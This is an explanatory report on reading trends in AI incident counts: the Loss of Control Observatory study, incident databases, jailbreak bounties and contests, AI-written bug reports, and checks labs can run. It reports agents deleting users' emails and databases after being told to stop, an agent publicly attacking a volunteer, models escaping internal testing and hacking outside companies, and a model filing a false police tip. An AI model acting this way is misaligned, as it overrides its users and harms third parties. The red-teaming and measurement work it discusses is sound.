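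The search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and used more than 1,000 keywords. A post had to mention AI, include either a word for misbehaviour or an expression of alarm, and contain an image or a link to a shared conversation. Two language models then narrowed the results.

| Stage | Number left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 | |
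| Candidate reports, after a cheap model removed irrelevant posts | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Credible reports, which a stronger model scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 | 0.5% |
| Distinct incidents, after deduplication | 698 | 78% |

The researchers told the cheap model to keep a post if in doubt, and the stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, to choose the lower score when two were possible. A post gets a 3 if its evidence could just as easily show an ordinary error. It gets a 5 if a screenshot or transcript makes scheming-related behaviour the more plausible explanation, even if the evidence is incomplete or the behaviour minor. A 9 requires unambiguous proof of serious, strategic and hidden misbehaviour.

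No incident scored 9, one scored 8, 29 scored 7, and 152 scored 6. The remaining 516, or 74% of the total, scored 5. The count therefore depends heavily on the cutoff the researchers chose. If the model had scored half of those 516 one point lower, the count would have been 440 instead of 698.

#### How well the scoring works

Two human experts scored 52 posts, and the researchers measured agreement using a form of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between Opus 4.6 and the experts' combined score, the best result among nine models.

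The model did about as well as another person probably would have, so this result doesn't show that it is a better judge. Averaging two people's scores cancels out some of their errors, so the average is easier to agree with than either person alone. If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, a third person who agreed with each of the other two at 0.70 would agree with their average at 0.70 / √0.85, or about 0.76. Part of the model's small lead may also be luck, because the researchers picked the best of nine models using the same 52 posts.

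A bigger uncertainty is how often the model gives a high score to a post that doesn't deserve one. It rejected more than 182,000 candidate reports. If it wrongly accepted 0.2% of that many posts, it would produce about 365 false reports, or 41% of the 895. A test on 52 posts is too small to detect an error rate that low. Even if the model had made no such mistake in the test, its true rate could plausibly have been as high as 6%. Nobody has measured the actual rate, which may be tiny because many of the rejected posts were probably jokes or advertisements that are easy to recognise.

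#### Counting each event once

The researchers merged duplicates in three stages. In the first, they grouped posts whose summaries used similar words, which reduced the 895 posts to 809 groups. In the second, they merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if their wording was at least slightly similar, which left 690 groups.

The last stage was a closer review of every group with three or more posts. It separated six posts about Claude deleting data, since each described a different user's loss. After this and a few other corrections, the total was 698. The paper calls this review manual, but its software list gives Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it.

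Deduplication mattered mainly because of one story, in which an AI agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails after she told it to stop. The story accounted for 112 of the 895 credible posts, an eighth of the count before deduplication.

The method also counted some incidents more than once. The review treated five posts mentioning the coding service Replit as five incidents because they were spread over 93 days. But by the paper's own descriptions, two of the posts concern the same deleted database, two concern the same erased codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of several companies' agents. The database deletion also appears to be one that Fortune covered in July 2025, almost three months before the study period began. A few such errors hardly affect a total of 698, but they show that the study dates an incident by when somebody posted about it, so old events can add to a recent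 rise, as they did in the complaints about Toyota.

### Did incidents increase, or only posts about them?

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the first 32 days of the study with the last 32. To test for noise, they also tracked two larger groups of posts on X.

| | First 32 days | Last 32 days | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Candidate reports, used to measure discussion of such behaviour | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
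| Negative posts about AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

If X had simply become busier, or its users angrier about AI, all three numbers should have grown at similar rates. Some kinds of scoring error are also unlikely to explain the rise in incidents. If the model had wrongly accepted a fixed share of candidate reports, these false incidents would have grown only 1.7 times, but the share of candidate reports counted as incidents rose from 0.2% to 0.6%.

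The researchers also used a regression to estimate the growth in incidents while holding the other two groups of posts constant. This adjustment lowered the estimated growth in daily incidents from about 47% a month to about 27%, so a substantial part of the growth moved together with the amount of discussion. The remaining growth is probably not due to chance, but the evidence for it weakened when the researchers allowed for incidents clustering on some days, which raised the p-value from below one in a billion to 0.006.

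A small p-value rules out chance but doesn't show which of the remaining causes is responsible. One possible cause is exposure. An AI system can delete files or send emails only if it works as an agent, with access to a user's computer or accounts. A fivefold rise in the use of agents could therefore explain the whole increase. Even so, negative posts about AI might barely have changed, because they also cover chatbots, generated images and job losses.

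Agent use almost certainly grew. OpenClaw, a popular free framework for running agents, came out in November 2025, and companies released several models designed for agent work during the study. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that by early 2026 developers had released hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools, and that half of the downloaded agents could operate in unconstrained environments. The paper lists major releases in November, December, February and March, so almost any rise in the count would have followed one of them.

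Users may also have started posting better evidence. A post normally needs a transcript or screenshot to score above 0, so whether an event counts can depend on what the user attaches. People who use coding agents have a written record of the agent's actions on their screens, and they may have learned that a complaint with a screenshot gets more attention. Better evidence would raise the share of candidate reports that qualify as incidents, and the study found that this share rose.

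Finally, people may have paid more attention to this kind of event. Two of the most widely shared cases, the email deletion and an agent's blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code, came in the last month of the study. People who had read these stories might have been quicker to notice and post about similar events, an effect called stimulated reporting.

The comparison groups are too broad to detect such a change. Suppose posts about agents disobeying their users made up 1% of candidate reports at the start, then increased fivefold because the subject got more attention. The total number of candidate reports would rise by only 4%.

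Several modest changes could together account for the whole increase. If agent use grew by a factor of 2.5, affected users became 1.4 times as likely to post, and their posts became 1.4 times as likely to include good evidence, recorded incidents would rise by a factor of 4.9 (2.5 × 1.4 × 1.4). These figures are invented, but none seems far-fetched over five months.

Controlling for discussion can also hide part of a genuine increase in incidents. Real incidents make people talk about misbehaving AI, so some of the growth in candidate reports may come from more incidents.

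Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede most of this. They write that more capable models, wider use of agents, changes in reporting and a greater tendency to misbehave could each explain the rise, and that they can't reliably track changes in that tendency. They add that many incidents never reach X, because some users don't recognise them and others can't share confidential work. The study is good evidence that credible public reports grew much faster than general complaints about AI, but weak evidence that a typical agent became more likely to misbehave, since it has no figures on how much people used agents.

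### The jump in July 2026

The Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). An increase this large is very unlikely to be chance, but June was a low starting point. July averaged 9.9 incidents a day, almost the same as the 10.0 a day recorded the previous winter, in the last month of the earlier study.

The Observatory also announced a record of 11.3 incidents a day for the 30 days to 7 August, compared with a peak of 10.5 a day in March. This difference could easily be chance. The new period had 338 incidents, while 30 days at the March rate would bring 315, and a random count of that size typically varies by about 18 in either direction. If people used agents at least 8% more than in March, public incidents did not rise relative to use.

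Changes in which models people could use may have contributed to the rise from June to July. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, so July was its first full month. X-Risk Daily (2026), an anonymous news digest, reported that the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. If that report is right and users abroad had regained access by July, the order would have lowered June's count and exaggerated the rise.

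Alarming news about AI models also came out in July. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78* reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped internal testing and hacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. It dates the story from 16 July. CERT-EU, which handles cybersecurity for the European Union's institutions, listed these cases among the period's notable events. Such stories might have made ordinary users more likely to post about an agent that had ignored an instruction.

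The published totals are 306 incidents for July and 338 for the 30 days from 9 July to 7 August. Both periods include 9 to 31 July, so if the totals come from the same data, the first seven days of August had 32 more incidents than the first eight days of July, a much higher daily rate. Either a reaction to the news or steady growth in the use of agents would produce this pattern.

Daily counts from before and after 16 July would be more informative, because the news can't have caused a rise that began before it. The Observatory could also check when the incidents happened, since publicity often leads people to report old ones. Or it could use a negative control, as the thyroxine study did, by comparing incidents that resemble the news stories, such as agents entering systems without permission, with incidents that don't, such as agents inventing results.

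The stories themselves should have added little to the count, because the study's method excludes events that happen in tests and counts a widely discussed event only once. But readers could easily have assumed they added more, because The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) described the July figure alongside the behaviour of Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during a security test. IT之家 included CLTR's caution that most of the recorded incidents had not yet caused major harm.

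InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) reports the Observatory's warning that its count reflects how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to discuss problems publicly. The article, from 8 September, reports that the share of incidents with more serious consequences had also risen. That share doesn't depend directly on total use, so it is somewhat better evidence of a change than the count. But it could also rise if people gave their agents access to more important files and accounts, or if minor failures became too familiar to post about.

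According to the same article, CLTR considered the most recent two months the highest so far. These were presumably July and August, because June was far below the March peak. The count therefore seems to have stayed high in August, although the article gives no August figure.

Counts from later months would be even harder to interpret. If publicity alone had caused the July rise, the rise should have faded with the news, but the news continued. In late September, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases of unexpected behaviour by their models. Exposure also grew that month when Meta released its Muse agents, which Matias and Zhang report quickly gained more than four million users. A high count in September would have been likely even if no existing model had changed.

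### Counts built from the news

Other public counts start from news articles instead of users' posts, so they depend even more on what journalists find interesting. Their definitions of an incident also vary widely.

| Source | What it contains | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of Control Observatory | Transcripts and screenshots that users post on X | 306 incidents in July 2026 |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents that editors add, largely from news reports | 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 |
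| OECD monitor | News articles that software classifies and groups into events | About 18,712 incidents and hazards in total |
| MIT tracker | The AI Incident Database's entries, reclassified by a language model | No separate count |

The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents in three months (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The Observatory recorded about twice as many in July alone. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the database contained only a small fraction of the incidents they had collected from X, probably because incidents such as a deleted folder are rarely newsworthy. They also note that incidents can take weeks or months to reach such a database. A monthly total of new entries therefore depends partly on when editors had time to add them.

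The AI Incident Database is broader than the Observatory in other ways. Its Incident 1697 concerns a former police officer in California who reportedly used a licence-plate reading system to track a woman he was seeing. The harm is real and involved AI, but the officer caused it, and it isn't evidence that the system malfunctioned. A lab that wanted to know whether models were becoming less reliable would have to remove cases like this before looking at the trend.

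The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger monitor that also includes hazards, which are events that could have led to harm. Software selects the entries using a broad definition of harm. For example, it classified job losses at the bank Barclays as an AI incident, based on a news story about the bank reducing its workforce by 5% as AI made some of its work more efficient.

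The monitor also records news about other people's counts as new incidents. In March, its software created the entry OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) from news of the CLTR study, which had collected 698 incidents. When newspapers covered the Observatory's July figure, the software created another entry, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Two extra entries among more than 18,000 make no practical difference, but they show that the monitor counts news stories about harm, so when several sources show an increase, they may be repeating one another.

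The same caution applies to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tracker. It takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to sort them by cause, type of harm and severity. A trend that appears in both the tracker and the database is therefore only one piece of evidence. The sorting still helps readers find the kind of incident they care about.

MIT presents many of its trends as proportions, which are easy to misread. For example, it found that the proportion of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. Over a similar period, systems that generate video, voices or images came to account for about half of all reported incidents, after a dramatic increase since 2022. That growth would lower the share of reliability failures even if their number stayed the same, so the fall may not mean that AI systems became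 more reliable. The same masking effect can hide a side effect in a drug database.

### When the share falls and the count rises

Changing the denominator can also reverse the overall trend. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. For example, if newspapers covered 1,000 incidents among 20,000 AI stories in one year and 1,500 among 50,000 the next, the number of incidents would rise by 50%, but their share would fall from 5% to 3%.

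Dividing by all AI news corrects for journalists' growing interest in AI. If newspapers hire more technology reporters, or the monitor follows more newspapers, both numbers should rise and the share should stay about the same. This correction is sensible for finding out whether AI news has become more negative.

The share of AI news that reports incidents doesn't correct for how much people use AI. In the example, if use doubled, reported incidents per unit of use fell by 25%. If use grew by only 20%, they rose by 25%. The share falls to 3% in either case. It would also fall after a year of large investments and product launches, because these generate many AI stories without making any system safer. Neither a falling share nor a rising count is enough to tell whether AI is getting safer.

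The CLTR study found the opposite trend, with incidents rising as a share of posts about AI misbehaviour. This doesn't contradict the OECD's figures, which compare harmful events of many kinds with all AI news. CLTR compares a narrow group of incidents with posts that its search selected for alarm. Each denominator adjusts for attention in one place, either the news or posts, but not for how much people use AI.

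### What companies would have to publish

Companies have the denominators that public incident counts lack. The most useful would be the amount of work agents do each month, separated by model version and measured in actions or hours, which would reflect how many chances agents had to do something wrong. The number of users is too crude, because one agent may answer a single question while another works unsupervised for a day. For deleted files, the denominator should cover only agents that were able to delete files.

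If agents worked for 10 million hours in June and 20 million in July (invented figures), the Observatory's 158 and 306 incidents would amount to 15.8 and 15.3 per million hours. The rate would have fallen slightly while the count nearly doubled. If agents worked for 10 million hours in both months, the rate would have nearly doubled too.

Even this would be a rate of public reports, which depends on how willing people are to post. To estimate the rate of incidents, a company would have to check a random sample of its agents' work, including work that nobody complained about. If it checked 100,000 hours in June and found 40 incidents, the total for 10 million hours would be about 4,000. The 158 public reports would represent about 4% of that total. Repeating the check in July would show whether agents had misbehaved more often or users had become more likely to post.

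Companies already have some of this information. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes the Axios report on the tens of thousands of cases under investigation, which described the problem as "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known". That number shows how incomplete the public counts may be, but it isn't a rate either, because it has no denominator. Companies may also define a case much more broadly than CLTR defines an incident. A company that searches its logs more thoroughly will find more cases, so it could look worse than one that doesn't search.

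*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that companies currently decide how, when and what to report. The Observatory has asked them to monitor and disclose serious incidents, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). Disclosure alone would improve the incident count but would not provide the denominator needed to calculate a rate. To make their figures comparable, companies would also need to agree on what counts as an incident and publish how much of their agents' work they had checked.

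Any such scheme would leave out models that people download and run on their own computers, because the developer usually has no record of what those models do. Matias and Zhang cite the growing abilities of these models as one reason to set up incident reporting that is independent of the companies. For these models, user reports may be the only evidence available, and even the amount of use would have to be estimated from surveys or download figures.

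## What changes when reporters are paid, organised or automated?

Most users in the complaint waves came across a fault while doing something else. Bounty hunters and contestants look for faults deliberately, often with AI tools, so the number of reports depends on how hard they search as well as on how many faults exist. More searching can multiply even the correct reports without any change in the product.

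### Prizes, contests and new targets

OpenAI pays outsiders who find a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that gets a model to answer a whole set of dangerous biology questions it should refuse. When applications for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) opened on 23 April, the reward for the first complete success was $25,000. OpenAI (2026) later raised it to $50,000 and added its newer model, GPT-5.6, but kept 27 July as the end date for testing GPT-5.5. The larger reward could attract more people, and the new model gave earlier entrants a reason to try again, but neither change made a model easier to break. Likewise, a fall in reports about GPT-5.5 after 27 July would not be evidence that the model had become harder to break, because OpenAI would have stopped paying for those reports.

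A contest can cause a spike in attempts to break a model by concentrating them into a few days. Anthropic invited people to try to jailbreak a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 3 to 10 February 2025, according to HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies. HackerOne reports in *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the model, and four teams earned a total of $55,000. Attempts to break Claude would have spiked that week because of the contest alone. An earlier Anthropic bounty was spread over two months, during which 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it.

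Changing what a programme accepts has a similar effect. On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities, so people could earn money for reports they might have posted on social media or kept to themselves. Infosecurity Magazine reports that jailbreaks that only produce rude language are out of scope, and that staff may move submissions between the safety and security programmes. A lab that charts only one of its programmes could mistake these transfers for a rise in reports.

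A published technique can also prompt people to look for more flaws. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, writes that when curl announces a batch of fixed vulnerabilities, researchers immediately give the fixes to AI models and look for similar mistakes. If someone published a new way around one AI model's safeguards, other labs would probably receive a rush of submissions too, even if they had not changed their models.

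AI labs rarely publish how many submissions they reject or merge as duplicates. HackerOne has reported that submissions across its platform rose by 76% in the year to March 2026, while the share identifying real vulnerabilities held at 25%. If the share stayed the same, the number of valid submissions also rose by 76%, so the increase was not just noise.

### What a reproducible submission proves

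Anthropic's security bounty pays only for reports with enough detail to reproduce the problem. Once an engineer has reproduced it, duplicate reports add no further proof that it exists. An opinion such as "Claude feels worse" gives the engineer no steps to follow, so the lab has to consider how many people independently agree.

Checking can also expose a false claim. After a researcher publicly shared examples of Fable 5 supposedly giving forbidden answers, Anthropic concluded that the model had not produced some of them. The rest contained only general information that was already public, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic was judging its own product, and an outsider would need its records to confirm where the answers came from.

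Independent rediscovery shows how easy a flaw is to find. If 10 of 50 teams that searched separately found the same flaw, another team of similar skill would have about a 20% chance of finding it, and so might an attacker. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale measures how easy a jailbreak is to discover, how much capability it unlocks, how broad that capability is and how easily someone could turn it into a weapon. Anthropic notes that the industry has no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. Without one, a count of jailbreaks gives trivial and dangerous ones the same weight.

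### How many flaws has nobody found?

The overlap between two searches can also be used to estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them and see how many marked ones are in the next catch.

Suppose team A finds 40 flaws in an AI model and team B independently finds 30, with 12 flaws on both lists. Team B found 12 of team A's 40 flaws, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the flaws, then its own 30 flaws are 30% of the total, which must be about 100:

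**total ≈ (A's flaws × B's flaws) / shared flaws = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100**

Together, the teams have found 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain. Because an overlap of 12 is small, the estimated total has a 95% range of roughly 65 to 130 from chance alone.

The method assumes that the two teams search independently. If both used the same AI tool and their overlap rose to 24, the estimate would fall to 50. The lab would think only four flaws remained to be found, when the teams might just have searched the same places. If the teams had instead specialised in different kinds of flaw and found only four in common, the estimate would rise to 300.

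It also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Suppose the model really has 400 flaws, 50 easy and 350 hard. Team A finds 30 of the easy ones and team B finds 20, so if they search independently, they will have about 12 in common. Each team also finds 10 of the hard ones, usually with no overlap. The lists again contain 40 and 30 flaws with 12 shared, so the estimate is still 100, a quarter of the true number.

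Finally, the model must stay the same during both searches, and the lab must recognise when two reports describe the same flaw. If the lab missed four of the 12 matches, the estimate would rise to 150. For AI models, what counts as a match is often unclear. For example, a jailbreak that works in ten wordings could be one flaw or ten. The estimate is therefore most useful as a warning that many flaws may remain, and a low estimate is poor evidence that a model is nearly free of them.

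### When software writes the reports

Automated searching can affect the number and quality of reports, as curl's experience shows. The project began paying for reports of security flaws in 2019. In July 2025, Stenberg (2025) estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* that about 20% of that year's submissions were "AI slop", or worthless machine-written material, and that only about 5% described genuine vulnerabilities. Some of the slop described functions and crashes that did not exist.

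Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. It returned to HackerOne in March after a brief absence, but did not bring back the reward (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*). By April, according to Stenberg (2026) in *High-Quality Chaos*, slop was no longer a problem, but there were more reports than ever. In May he said reports were arriving four to five times as often as in 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2026).

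| Period | Reports to curl | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025, with a reward | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| Spring 2026, without a reward | More than 1 a day by May | 15–16% |
| First week of August 2026, after a month's closure | 7 | 1 |
| One automated scan, November 2026 | 45 at once | 5 |

These rates amount to about one genuine vulnerability every ten weeks in early 2025 and about one a week in spring 2026. The rate rose because better tools helped people notice a larger share of the flaws, not because curl had become ten times less secure. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) points out that "these bugs already existed" when discussing that spring's wave of discoveries across the software industry.

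Ending the reward may have reduced the slop, but it can't fully explain the better reports, because reports about the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, improved in a similar way. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a kernel maintainer, as writing that the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day, and that most were now correct. AI tools had probably become better at finding real bugs.

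Automated scanners are still poor at judging how serious a bug is. In November 2026 an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classified another 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and following the advice in the remaining report would have created the vulnerability it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, but most overstated its severity. Even so, the maintainers couldn't safely ignore the service's reports, because in September a researcher at Anthropic had used it to find one of curl's worst flaws in years.

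AI tools also make duplicates more common. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that people using similar tools kept sending the kernel's private security list the same flaws, according to Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow* (2026). The kernel project now requires people to treat any bug they found with AI help as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. Two reports from people who have never met may therefore come from the same model given nearly the same instructions. Such reports show that the flaw is easy to find with that model, but they don't come from the independent searches that capture–recapture requires.

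#### The cost of checking

Checking a report often takes far more work than producing it. According to Stenberg's slides, assessing each curl report takes hours to days. The slides also include an example from the company Contrast Security, in which a scan of a business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, checking them would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

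Valsorda (2026) argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that security teams now struggle mainly to decide which findings are real, since anyone can use AI to find possible flaws. Senders can help by doing more of the checking themselves. In a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, staff reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

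Projects also have to check the code changes that contributors send. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. Respondents estimated that about a quarter of the changes were "low quality or AI-generated", rising to nearly a third on large projects. These figures don't measure how much of the work was bad, because the category includes good work written with AI. Three in four maintainers used AI tools to help vet what they received.

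An automated report may have no human witness. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, one of several unintended actions that Anthropic disclosed in October. Fortune and The Business Times covered the police's anger at the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip. It was marked as spam, but a count of incoming tips would still have included it. If AI agents can fill in a lab's feedback form, the lab may also receive complaints that no user decided to send.

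### Organised campaigns

People can also coordinate their reports without pay or automation. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite new petitions, after announcing that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

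Even a group this small can produce a large spike. In a service with 100 million users, 0.1% is 100,000 people. If a tenth of them complained, the lab would receive 10,000 complaints without anyone else objecting. The lab could tell from this that some people cared a great deal about the model, but most of these protesters were asking OpenAI to keep GPT-4o, not reporting a fault in it.

But some of the campaign's claims could be checked, and at least one was right. In September 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was switching them away from GPT-4o mid-conversation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a system that could send individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a different model. These users had a shared motive to complain, but because they cared about GPT-4o, they were also likely to notice when another model replaced it. A lab should count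 a campaign's repeated messages once but still check each factual claim separately, because coordination doesn't show that a claim is false.

#### Can software recognise fake reports?

Review websites look for signs of coordination such as repeated wording, new accounts, shared devices and groups of accounts that review the same products within days of one another. In 2011 Myle Ott and colleagues tried to detect fake reviews from the text alone. They collected 400 genuine hotel reviews and paid people to write 400 fake ones. Their software classified about 90% of the reviews correctly, while three human judges scored between 53% and 62%.

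In 2013, Arjun Mukherjee and colleagues tried a similar method on reviews from a real website, Yelp, and accuracy fell to about 68%. Adding information about the reviewers' behaviour, such as how many reviews they posted in a day, raised it above 80%. But nobody knew for certain which Yelp reviews were fake, so the researchers measured agreement with Yelp's filter, which also makes mistakes.

Even a filter with 90% accuracy would remove many honest reports. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports are fake, and the filter removes 90% of the fake reports and 10% of the honest ones. It would remove 45 fake reports and 95 honest ones, so about two-thirds of the reports it removed would be honest.

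A filter for coordinated reviews would probably have a higher error rate during a real fault. Many people might create accounts on the same day to describe the same symptom in similar words, which is the pattern the filter flags. A lab could use the filter to group similar complaints and then read a few from each group, but it shouldn't delete complaints automatically.

### Whom do the remedies silence?

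Curl tried several ways to discourage slop before it abolished its reward. LWN reports that curl asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Bans did not work well either, because a banned person could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat but could also frighten off an inexperienced person with a real finding.

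A lab could instead prioritise people whose past reports were good. This would disadvantage newcomers, and Stenberg writes that most reports to a project like curl come from people who have never sent it one before. The problem is even greater for ordinary users of AI models, who may only ever have one serious fault to report.

A fairer scoring system would start everyone at the average share of valid reports. Suppose that average is 15%, and the lab gives it the same weight as ten past reports. A newcomer then scores 15%, someone with five valid reports out of ten scores 33%, and someone with none out of ten scores 7.5%. Newcomers rank below proven reporters without falling to the bottom. However, the person at 7.5% could double their score by opening a new account.

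Requiring a reproducible example saves the most work, and it is a reasonable condition for paying a reward. Requiring one before reading a complaint would exclude people who met an intermittent fault, closed the conversation, can't share it because it contains confidential medical or company information, or were harmed by someone else's use of a model. AI has made examples easier to produce, so a polished report is no longer good evidence that its author worked hard on it. The examples are still as useful as before because engineers can run them.

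A deposit would make a false report cost money, somewhat as trading on a false rumour does, but it can deter ordinary users without stopping people who submit automated guesses. Suppose a lab takes a $20 deposit for each report and returns it only if the report is valid. A user who is 60% sure of a fault and expects no reward would lose $8 on average by reporting it. Someone who sends machine-written guesses to a $10,000 bounty, each with a 1% chance of success, would still gain about $80 per guess on average. The deposit would have to exceed $101 to make the guesses unprofitable, and few ordinary users would risk that much to report a bug.

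Limiting the number of reports protects staff, but the lab loses whatever the excluded people would have told it. Anthropic (2025) kept one bounty invite-only so it could respond to submissions promptly. Curl closed its intake for all of July 2026, which Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, calls possibly its best decision in a long while. He expected a backlog when it reopened, but Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, counted only seven reports in the first week. People may have found little in July or given up on reporting what they found.

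If a lab has more reports than it can read, a random sample is better than the first ones to arrive, which may all come from one viral thread. Suppose 5% of 1,000 complaints describe the same real fault. If staff read 100 at random, they have less than a 1% chance of missing it. But they have a 90% chance of missing a fault that only one person reported, so they should still read every complaint in the most serious categories.

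Another option is to let people see what others have already reported. Tom's Hardware explains that reporters can't avoid sending duplicates to a private list, because they can't see what is on it. Since 26 October 2026 curl has handled all but its most serious vulnerabilities in public, which also lets volunteers help assess them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws. An AI lab would have to remove private conversations and working jailbreaks before publishing its reports. Public reports would reduce duplicates but make copying easier, and the lab would learn less about how many people could find the same flaw on their own.

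## How can a lab test whether a spike reflects a real change?

A lab can't tell from user reports alone whether a model has changed, however carefully it sorts them. It also has to examine the model, the software around it and the sessions of users who never complained. Five checks, ordered roughly by the effort they take, cover most of this work. Someone should read each report of severe harm as soon as it arrives, without waiting for these checks.

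| Check | Result that points to a fault | Result that points away from one |
|---|---|---|
| Merge duplicates | Many separate sessions remain | Most reports repeat a few posts |
| Extract specific symptoms | Separate users describe the same unusual symptom | The reports share only an opinion or a theory |
| Reproduce the symptom | It is more common on the new version than on the old one | It is equally common on both |
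| Match the onset to the log of changes | A change that could cause the symptom reached these users just before it began | The symptom began before any such change |
| Compare affected and unaffected groups | Only groups that received the change got worse | All groups got worse by the same amount |

### Working through the checks

After merging duplicates, the lab should record how many copies each report had, because that number measures attention. An estimated branching ratio can't replace merging, because it doesn't identify which reports are copies.

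Staff can then separate what each user saw from the user's explanation. They might record "Claude sabotaged my training run" as "the model changed a setting without being asked", along with the software version and the time of the session. The session time matters more than the time of the post, because people often report old events once a story breaks. Labelling the symptoms also lets the lab check whether one of them makes up an unusual share of reports (disproportionality).

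To reproduce a symptom, engineers need the prompt and the user's conditions, including the app version, settings, servers and session age. An intermittent fault also takes many runs to find. If it appears in 10% of runs, ten runs will miss it 35% of the time, and engineers need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They should run the old version just as often, because a symptom that appears in 10% of runs on both versions isn't new.

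An investigation can miss a real fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the developer johnzfitch, describes one that reached users of OpenAI's Codex programming tool on 1 October 2025. It was still there on 31 October, when OpenAI reported that a full-time investigation had found no single large problem. johnzfitch sent OpenAI a cause, a reproduction and measurements on 8 January 2026, and says the fault was fixed the next day. This is the developer's own account, and it can't explain why the Codex complaints began, because they had increased two weeks before the fault shipped.

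The log of changes has to cover much more than the model. *Don't Blame the LLM* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a July 2026 study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues of the "scaffolding" around coding agents, the software that manages their prompts, tools and memory. The study found that the scaffolding was often responsible when an agent got worse after an upgrade. Developers tend to blame the model in these cases. A useful log therefore includes system prompts, default settings, routing rules, server software and safety filters, and records when each change reached each group of users.

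A large lab makes so many changes that one of them will precede almost any spike. Engineers can test a suspected change by using it to predict something they haven't yet checked. For example, if a bug in resumed sessions caused the spike, users who never resume a session should have no more trouble than before.

### Comparing groups: an invented example

The comparison should use an outcome that doesn't depend on who complains, because a group that sends no reports may still have the fault. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a Reddit user who pointed out that people notice worse answers when they work with a model directly, but in automated pipelines a fault can stay hidden for several tasks.

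Suppose a lab updates its coding agent on the desktop app but not on the web. (All figures here are invented.) Complaints spike, and a news story accuses the agent of careless edits. The lab measures how often users undo an edit, using 50,000 desktop sessions and 50,000 web sessions from each period.

| | Week before | Week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop users, who received the update | 8.0% | 11.0% | +3.0 points |
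| Web users, who did not | 6.0% | 7.5% | +1.5 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | +1.5 points |

The web users' rise can't come from the update. Perhaps they read the story and checked the agent's work more strictly. If the story had the same effect on desktop users, it explains half of their increase, and the update explains the other 1.5 points. This method is called difference-in-differences. Allowing only for chance, the 95% range for the update's effect is about 1.0 to 2.0 points, or somewhat wider if the same people account for many sessions.

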